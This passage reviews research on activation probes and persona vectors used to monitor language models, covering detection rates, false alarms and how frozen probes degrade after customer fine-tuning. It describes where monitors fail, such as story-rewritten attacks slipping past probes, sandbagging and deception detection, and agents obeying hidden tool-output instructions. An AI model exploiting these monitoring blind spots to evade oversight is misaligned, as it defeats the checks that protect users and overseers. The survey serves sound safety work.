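A sparse autoencoder is expensive to build, and someone still has to work out which of its features matter. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), started instead from a trait they could name, such as evil or sycophancy. They had a model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then subtracted one set of average activations from the other. Scaled to length 1, the resulting trait direction is:

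d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Here h⁺ is the average activation when the model shows the trait, h⁻ is the average when it does not, and the bars mean the length of the difference. To see how far fine-tuning has moved a model along the trait, researchers run the same prompts through both versions and calculate:

movement = (h_after − h_before) · d

Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between this movement and how much of the trait a model showed after fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues supply an error rate, which a provider cannot get from a correlation across models. They built a similar "evil" vector and used it to judge 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs on four open models. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The training data came from three datasets that they had not used to set up the monitor.

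They compared the vector with simpler signals and with their own monitor, which combines seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | Safe checkpoints flagged (of 251) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| "Evil" persona vector | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| Size of the activation change, in any direction | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
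| Training loss | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) |

The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. If those rates carried over to a commercial service, 1,000 harmless customer fine-tunes would produce about 255 false flags, compared with 20 for the seven directions. But part of the seven directions' advantage comes from the statistical model that turns the measurements into a prediction. When Nghiem and colleagues used the same simple linear model for the seven directions as for the persona vector, the seven directions missed 36 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 53 safe ones.

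Ordinary fine-tuning may explain many of the false flags, since it also moves activations a long way. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that when versions of Qwen3-8B-Base were trained on 24 different traits, about half of each activation shift lay along a direction common to all of them. Nghiem and colleagues saw something similar in their extreme-sports experiment, where training Llama on sensible advice moved activations 72% as much as training it on dangerous advice, but produced almost no misaligned answers.

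The seven-direction monitor gave little advance warning during training. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that each check needs only 115 neutral prompts and no generated answers.

The monitor also must be recalibrated when the type of training changes. Nghiem and colleagues had set it up on models with low-rank adapters, and on fully fine-tuned models it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model it missed all of them, and refitting it cut the miss rate to 16.4%. Refitting did not solve the problem for models that were already misaligned when training began. This matters for services such as Microsoft's, where a customer can fine-tune an already fine-tuned model.

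### Screening the training data

Trait directions can also help predict, before training begins, how a dataset will change a model. Chen and colleagues compared the answers in a training set with the answers the model would have given to the same questions. If the training answers lie much further along the "evil" direction than the model's own, training on them will probably shift the model in that direction. The method can flag single examples as well as whole datasets, and it may catch examples whose wording looks harmless.

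Two studies from late 2026 show why a provider shouldn't rely on screening alone. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own could create a hidden backdoor once clean data was added.

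The first result means that a file can pass inspection and still do damage. The second undermines the stricter precaution of training a test model on the suspicious examples alone. Screening is still useful for rejecting plainly bad files, but to clear a file, the provider has to test a model trained on the whole file.

### Judging a model and judging an exchange

Researchers use persona features and trait directions to assess a whole fine-tuned model, but a deployed activation monitor has to assess one exchange at a time. Although both methods use activations, success at one task does not establish success at the other.

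Even small changes stand out in a model-level signal, because the provider can run the same prompts through the base model and the customer's version and average the activation differences. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could work out from such differences what a model had been fine-tuned for. Wang and colleagues could separate their aligned and misaligned models with a single prompt, but they still had to compare activations before and after training.

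A monitor on live traffic normally reads activations only from the customer's model, and it has to distinguish that model's harmful exchanges from its harmless ones. If fine-tuning raises a feature's activation by 0.2 on every exchange, the average also rises by 0.2, which may be enough to mark the model as misaligned. But the ranking of exchanges stays the same, so the feature is no better than before at distinguishing harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

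Most answers from a misaligned model are also unremarkable. On Betley and colleagues' 48 questions, 6% of answers were misaligned, and knowing that the model is misaligned does not identify which ones. A monitor that looks for harmful requests could miss them, because the users may have asked something innocent. It would have to check the model's answers, and its designers would need to have tested it on bad answers to harmless questions.

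Exchange-level monitors do have the advantage of running on the customer's real prompts. A model-level check uses prompts chosen by the provider, so it may miss misalignment that appears only in a particular context. Nghiem and colleagues did not test their monitor on deliberately hidden backdoors. An exchange-level monitor will process any exchange in which a user's prompt triggers the bad behaviour, but it still has to classify the answer as harmful.

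## The probes Google and Anthropic built, and what their tests covered

Google and Anthropic have both published tests of probes that score individual exchanges or requests, and have run probes on live traffic. The results show why providers want activation monitors, but each result is specific to a particular harm, kind of text and model.

### Why probes cost so little

Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks were separate language models, and they raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A linear probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each. A probe that reads every layer needs this many operations per token:

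2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe, because it processes the text from scratch instead of reusing the main model's activations.

In practice, a probe slows the server more than the arithmetic suggests, because the server may have to hold back each token until its score arrives. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown at Reflection AI in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own.

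The saving also ties the probe to one set of weights, because the probe has no separate model that a customer's fine-tuning would leave unchanged. If the probe reads L layers, fine-tuning changes the sum inside its sigmoid by

w₁·Δh₁ + w₂·Δh₂ + … + w_L·Δh_L

where each term is the effect at one layer. The terms may add up or cancel out, so it isn't obvious whether reading more layers makes a probe more or less stable.

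### Google's probes for cyber misuse

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work. The probes read only the user's input, not the model's answers.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. None of the training examples were long prompts, but some test prompts were about a million tokens long. The probe designs differed mainly in how they combined the scores of individual tokens.

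The simplest design averages w·h over the whole prompt, so a 100-token harmful request inside a 900,000-token prompt gets about 0.01% of the weight. A second design keeps a moving average in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value it reaches as the prompt's score. A few suspicious tokens are enough to trigger it, but a long harmless prompt has many places where a false alarm could occur.

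An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. With one set of learned weights, its score is

Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it, q determines how much the token counts, and v determines how harmful it looks. In an ordinary attention probe, the sums run over the whole prompt. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests calculates a score for every ten-token window and keeps the highest.

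| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

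The averaged linear probe missed almost every long attack but did only moderately worse than the others on short ones, so a provider that tested only short attacks would not have known about the failure. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Other changes in traffic remained difficult. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The selected probe's overall error was 2.6%, but this measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even when many attacks get through.

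Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Google used the findings in developing probes for user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper does not report the deployed probes' accuracy on live traffic.

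### Anthropic's cheap monitors and Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic had studied similar methods in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. They trained each monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared it with separate classifiers of several sizes. They measured performance with a version of AUC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the lowest rates.

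A linear probe with a moving average performed slightly better than a separate classifier that needed about 2% of the main model's computation. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, which needed 0.6%.

The researchers also retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier. It matched or slightly beat a separate classifier about a quarter of the main model's size. The retrained layer is more flexible than a linear probe, but it still takes activations from the main model's earlier layers as input, so a customer's fine-tuning can affect it too.

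The test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written to attack other safeguards on Claude 3.5 models. Nobody attacked the new monitors directly, and Cunningham and colleagues caution that the probes might do worse if someone did.

Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, went through that kind of test. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it checks the model's answers as well as the user's requests. A linear probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores (before the sigmoid):

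final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which usually means scoring live exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

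People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. This is strong evidence that the complete system protects the model Anthropic tested, but it doesn't show how much the probe contributed.

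A cascade can also make a second-stage text classifier depend on the probe in front of it, because the classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates. Suppose a probe escalates 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 90% of those, or about 86. If fine-tuning reduces the number escalated to 60, the system catches only 54, even if the second stage is as accurate as before. In Anthropic's design, the probe also supplies more than half of the final score for the exchanges that reach the second stage. Google's cascade has a similar weakness whenever the probe confidently scores a harmful prompt as harmless.

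### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

A probe can lose accuracy even when the model does not change. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, including ordinary medical ones. They trained the probes on synthetic data and tested them on six outside datasets. The mean AUC was above 0.91, but the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

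Individual words caused some of the probe's errors. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". As few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe's performance significantly. A provider that can obtain such examples from a customer's traffic may therefore be able to correct part of the problem with little labelling.

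An August 2026 replication on five open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters found a much larger loss. It used three datasets of honest and deceptive answers that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had published with a study of Llama-3.3-70B. In that study, AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The smaller models' probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. In 30 tests that each used a different dataset from the one used for training, the average fell to 0.468, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

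The probes trained on role-playing did worst on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Their AUC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually scored deceptive answers below honest ones. The role-playing data consisted of free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned the format instead of deception. The small models also processed text written by the 70B model, not their own answers. These results show that a probe's high score on one dataset can be almost useless for predicting its performance on another, but they don't refute Apollo's findings on the larger model.

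Changes in traffic also affect the false-alarm rate. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag 5% of harmless sessions with Reflection AI's Beam model. At that threshold, it flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate set of coding work, but about 19% of harmless sessions in a small set from Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 19% estimate has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points, but the difference is still large.

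*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined how well probes perform at a fixed alarm threshold. On McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark, a monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64% of cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. In another test, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.922, yet at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the result as insufficiently supported.

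Even setting a threshold requires a minimum amount of data. If a provider uses the highest score among m independent harmless examples as the threshold, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most

(1 − α)^m

To keep that chance below 5%, the provider needs 59 harmless examples for a 5% false-alarm limit and 299 for a 1% limit. These examples must resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. They don't measure how many harmful cases it will catch.

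### Which models the results cover

The main studies supply some parts of a monitoring guarantee more fully than others.

| Study | Model | Harm and text tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cyber misuse; user prompts | 91.4% of short attacks and 97.0% of long ones caught; 0.7% and 1.2% false alarms on ordinary prompts |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3 Sonnet family | Biological weapons; user prompts | Linear probe comparable to a classifier about 2% of the model's size |
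| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Weapons of mass destruction; full exchanges | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts; 0.05% of live traffic marked for refusal |
| Alfano and colleagues | Beam | Cyber misuse; agent sessions | 93.1% of harmful passages caught; 5.4% of harmless sessions flagged |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | High-stakes conversations; six outside datasets | 43% caught at 1% false alarms |

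The Google and Reflection AI results come closest to a full guarantee, but the figures depend heavily on the test set and threshold. When Alfano and colleagues tightened their threshold to flag only 1% of harmless sessions, the share of harmful passages caught fell from 93.1% to 65.0%. Anthropic's 2026 results include a refusal rate but no recall figure for live traffic. Calculating recall would require knowing how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

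None of these studies reports a test on a customer's fine-tuned model. Kramár and colleagues mention fine-tuning services only when citing other work. The studies therefore don't show whether the probes would lose accuracy on a customer's model, whether Google and Anthropic use them on such models, or whether they refit them first.

Kramár and colleagues repeated some experiments on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, but they fitted new probes to its activations. The results are evidence that the designs work on another model, but they don't show that a probe fitted on one model works on another. A probe usually can't run on a model of a different size, because the list of activations has a different length. A customer fine-tune normally keeps the same length, so a frozen probe will run and produce plausible-looking scores even if they are no longer accurate.

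The base model may also have changed. Google published error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its current fine-tuning instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example model, and it has not published probe results for that model.

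## Testing old probes on fine-tuned models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on fine-tuned open models, which the Google and Anthropic studies had not done. Several other researchers have since published related experiments. Frozen probes often lost accuracy after fine-tuning. The size of the loss depended on what the probes detected, how researchers built them, and whether the test measured AUC or errors at the old alarm threshold.

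### A benchmark of 2,520 cases

Duan fitted linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four monitoring tasks. The first set of probes detected harmful requests, and the second detected personal data in otherwise closely matched passages. The third, the refusal monitor, used the public test set XSTest to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The fourth recognised high-stakes conversations, which came from synthetic templates. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan fitted five versions of each on different random samples of the training data.

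The models then went through twelve kinds of change while the probes stayed the same. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Three added low-rank adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safety data, and one on examples of removing personal data from text. Three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, here on safety data.

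The full design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed only 2,520 of them because three quantized versions did not exist for Gemma. Every completed cell started with an AUC of at least 0.75. Before the main run, Duan set two failure criteria: a drop in AUC of 0.05 or more, and a final AUC below 0.70.

| Change to the model | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
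|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

At any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantized cells failed, compared with more than 35% in each fine-tuned group. Duan's explanation is that quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change its output and puts no limit on how far the activations move. Merging the adapter into the main weights made almost no difference, so a provider cannot avoid the problem by keeping the two separate.

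The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight adapters, four for each model, and the five probes in each group share most of their training data. The comparison between QLoRA and LoRA is also uneven, because the QLoRA adapters used only safety data while the LoRA figures combine three kinds of data.

### Personal data, refusal and hidden losses in recall

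Some monitors were far more fragile than others.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Median change in recall at 5% false alarms | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
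| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% |

These figures include the quantized models, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantization accounted for 16 of the 768 large drops. Even if all 16 involved the personal-data monitor, that monitor still had a large drop in at least 344 of its 420 fine-tuned cells, or 82%. Its AUC ended below 0.70 in about 43% of them.

The personal-data probes started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller drop was enough to put them below 0.70. One of the three training datasets also taught the models to rewrite text containing personal data, which may have changed the activations these probes relied on. But training on safety data did not degrade the refusal monitor nearly as much, so a provider cannot assume that a monitor will fail just because the customer's data covers the same subject.

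In some cases, AUC changed little even though recall fell substantially. The high-stakes monitor's AUC fell by a median of only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate requires a new threshold for the changed model, so these figures do not show what happens if the provider keeps the old threshold. They are also rough estimates, because each test set had at most about 300 prompts and a 1% rate allowed at most one or two false alarms.

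Probes that read a model's answers may degrade more after fine-tuning than probes that read only the user's prompt. In a separate check of 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on answers and by 0.030 for probes on prompts. The sample is small, but the result matters for systems such as Anthropic's, which check both prompts and answers.

### Drift, erasure and a shift in scores

A frozen probe can fail because the signal has moved, the signal has disappeared, or every score has shifted. Each problem needs a different response. A model with two activations per token is enough to show how the three problems differ.

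Suppose harmless prompts cluster around the point (0, 0) and harmful prompts around (1, 0), both with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. A probe with w = (1, 0) uses only the first activation, so it gives the centre of the harmful group a score of 1 (leaving out the constant and the sigmoid). A threshold of 1.16 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful prompts.

Now suppose fine-tuning rotates the harmful signal by 60 degrees. The centre of the harmful group moves to (cos 60°, sin 60°), or about (0.5, 0.87), and the old probe gives it a score of

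(1, 0) · (0.5, 0.87) = 0.5

The two centres are still a distance of 1 apart, so the model distinguishes the groups as well as it did before. A refitted probe with w = (0.5, 0.87) recovers the full signal:

(0.5, 0.87) · (0.5, 0.87) ≈ 1

This is drift. In erasure, by contrast, both groups would end up around the same point, and no new probe could separate them.

A uniform shift in scores leaves the AUC intact but puts the old threshold in the wrong place. For the same two groups of prompts, the effects compare as follows:

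| Effect of fine-tuning | AUC of old probe | False alarms at old threshold | Recall at old threshold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | None needed |
| Harmful signal rotates by 60° | 0.76 | 1% | 9% | Refit the probe or map the activations back |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% | Choose a new threshold |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% | Choose a new threshold |
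| Harmful signal disappears | 0.50 | 1% | 1% | None at this layer |

The rotation and the downward shift both reduce recall to 9%, but AUC falls only after the rotation. Lowering the threshold restores the original recall after the shift. After the rotation, the old threshold already gives a 1% false alarm rate, and lowering it to raise recall would cause more false alarms.

Most of the damage in Duan's benchmark looks like drift. In 42 cells, new probes fitted to the changed models' activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Cao and colleagues similarly found that a model could stop refusing harmful requests while its activations still distinguished them from harmless ones. But the signal is of little use to a provider until someone fits a new probe, which normally requires labelled examples for every customer's model.

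### Old thresholds on new models

The benchmark did not measure false alarms at the original threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later version of the model. They made 18 comparisons using 16 public updates, such as from a pre-trained model to its chat version.

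The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

When Mistral-7B's developer turned the raw model into a chat model, the false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% on one dataset. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because harmful prompts scored higher as well. Updating the chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. Recall fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The drop in recall is more dangerous than the rise in false alarms, because a provider that sees fewer alarms may think its traffic has become safer.

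Small increases in false alarms also add up when a monitor checks a task repeatedly. Gao gives the formula for a harmless task that goes through n independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of p:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten checks, a rise in p from 1% to 15% increases the share of harmless tasks that set off an alarm from about 10% to 80%.

Shire and Kim also trained their own low-rank adapters on the raw Mistral-7B model, which is closer to what a customer does. After 25 training steps on the everyday instructions in Alpaca, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times the target, and after 100 steps it was about 10 times, so longer training did not necessarily move the scores further. The Alpaca result is encouraging for ordinary customers, though it comes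 from one model without chat training. Alpaca is known to weaken refusals, yet it shifted the monitor's false-alarm rate much less than the safety data did. A provider that adds refusal examples to a customer's file to preserve refusals might therefore disrupt its own monitor.

A new threshold is easy to find and requires no new labels. In nine of the comparisons, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. This brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. But the new threshold could not repair the small loss in ranking. In the Mistral update that caused a 15.1% false-alarm rate, recall at the new threshold was 35%, compared with 40% on the original model.

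### Mapping activations back

Realignment repairs drift without labelled examples. The provider runs the same unlabelled prompts through the base model and the customer's version, and records the activations from each. For prompt i, call these hᵢ and hᵢ′. It then looks for a matrix A that turns the new activations back into something close to the old ones, for example by minimising

Σ ‖hᵢ − Ahᵢ′‖²

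The frozen probe then scores the mapped activations:

score = sigmoid(w·(Ah′) + b)

In the rotation example, A would turn (0.5, 0.87) back into (1, 0), and the old probe would again give a score of 1. The method suits a fine-tuning service because the provider has both models and can choose the prompts.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cases, fitting a separate map for each model, update and layer. The probe did not need repair in 105 cases, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. For the personal-data monitor, the best results had AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. For harmful requests, they ranged from 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the recovery depended on matching the two models' activations for the same prompts.

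All 111 probes counted as repaired partly because the definition of repair was lenient. A probe qualified if it regained half of its lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90, and one that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71, after recovering only a fifth of its loss. The results for personal data and harmful requests were much better than the rule required, but the perfect score does not mean that every probe worked as well as before.

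Realignment also did not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim applied it to 27 model changes, including their nine adapters, and the AUC held up in all of them. But the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 when they fitted the map by ridge regression, which penalises large entries in A, and in 13 when they used orthogonal Procrustes, which allows A only to rotate or reflect the activations. A provider that realigns a probe should therefore choose a new threshold afterwards.

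A probe may work poorly even when the mapped activations closely match the original ones. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) tested the harder task of transferring probes between different models, using 30 pairings of six models. Rotations fitted on 600 ordinary sentences preserved 94% to 99.5% of the probes' advantage over guessing on their main tasks about the prompt. More flexible maps matched the sentences' activations better but transferred the probes less well, because they distorted the directions the probes used.

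Probes that predict a model's own behaviour transferred less well. When Alpman and Altun trained a logistic probe to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUC fell from 0.82 on the original model to 0.62 on another, partly because the two models changed their answers on different prompts. Fine-tuning also changes behaviour, so a realigned probe may still detect a harmful request but mispredict how the customer's model will respond.

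Other research has found realignment less dependable than Duan's results suggest. Shire and Kim describe a study that followed OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through successive stages of training. Realignment recovered much of the accuracy of a refitted probe, but it sometimes fell well short of that or did worse than the old probe left unchanged.

### Replications and conflicting results

At Qualcomm, Bakker and Louizos repeated part of the benchmark in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). They fitted refusal probes with XSTest on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the same six layers Duan used. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught them to refuse unsafe requests.

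Fine-tuning again reduced the average AUC more than quantization did. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.080 to 0.098 on the smaller model and by 0.048 to 0.081 on the larger one. Quantization alone lowered it by at most 0.036 on the smaller model and 0.003 on the larger one.

Two of the benchmark's more specific findings did not replicate. The refusal monitor had been the most stable of Duan's four, but here its average loss was at least 0.05 in seven of eight settings. QLoRA did more damage than ordinary LoRA in only two of four comparisons. The teams used different fine-tuning data, which may explain some of the disagreement. A provider should not exempt a monitor from testing just because it did well in one benchmark.

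Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss of AUC after much heavier training. Tsatsos used XSTest to fit probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it with 800,000 training examples. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set of prompts.

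In these models too, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated, by 17 to 35 degrees. If the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clusters, a rotation by an angle θ should leave the old probe with a fraction cos θ of the available separation. That predicts 82% to 86% for the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions they did not use.

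The choice of layer probably explains some of the disagreement between the studies. Duan counted failures at all six preset layers, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the original model, as did Shire and Kim, and as a provider presumably would. At the chosen layer, none of Shire and Kim's nine adapters made the average probe stale by Duan's criteria. In their tests of released updates, AUC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers, and by 0.157 when they put a weaker penalty on large probe weights. The benchmark's 43% failure rate therefore describes a typical probe at a typical layer, and a carefully chosen probe may well do better.

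But the more optimistic results measure AUC, which doesn't show whether the old threshold still works. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the original models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Shire and Kim also cite an anonymous 2026 study in which thresholds drifted even though rankings held up. The drift was smaller when the model had chat training before the update. Customers usually start from such a model, so their fine-tuning may cause less drift than turning a raw model into a chatbot.

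It is hard to say how often the probes on a commercial service would fail. Duan worked alone and tested only single-layer linear probes on two small models. By contrast, Google's selected probe passes activations through a small neural network, and Anthropic's linear probe feeds a cascade. The benchmark's adapters also changed the activations only as a side effect of ordinary training, so a customer trying to fool the monitor could cause higher failure rates than the benchmark measured.

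### Sparse autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Researchers had asked a similar question about sparse autoencoders. The student project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024) took autoencoders trained on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b and ran them on fine-tuned versions of those models. The Mistral version had learned mathematics, and the Gemma version had learned Python. (Gemma-2b is a first-generation model, not the Gemma-2-2B in Duan's benchmark.)

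The project measured how much of the variation in the activations each autoencoder could reconstruct. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always using the average activation, and a negative score is worse than that.

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma-2b, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained on the original model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variation explained on the fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
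| Average similarity of activations before and after (1 = same direction) | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The Mistral autoencoder still worked, with some loss, while the Gemma one failed completely. But the Python training may not have caused that failure. The Gemma autoencoder was trained on the raw model, while the fine-tune started from the chat version, so the fine-tune was two rounds of training away from the raw model. Earlier work had found that the same autoencoder failed on the chat version, whose weights were unusually far from the raw model's. Gemma may also be an exception. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 in which autoencoders trained on raw models reconstructed the chat versions' activations only 7% to 8% worse. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder also remained useful on briefly fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

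A linear probe can still work after a change that breaks an autoencoder, because the probe needs only one direction to stay the same, while the autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation. Even in the Gemma fine-tune, about 10% of the sampled features still responded to much the same text as before. But a provider that uses autoencoder features to assess customers' models, as Wang and colleagues did, has to check that the autoencoder still works on each of them.

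### Predicting which monitors will fail

A provider with thousands of customer models might want to know which monitors to check first. Duan trained statistical models to predict each probe's loss of AUC from information available before testing the changed model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the harmful and harmless groups were in the original activations. Duan compared these predictions with those from a lookup table of average losses in similar cases.

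The predictor was trained on all groups but one, then ranked the cells in the held-out group by expected loss, to imitate a new situation. In the rank correlations below, 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One of the twelve updates | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
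| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 |

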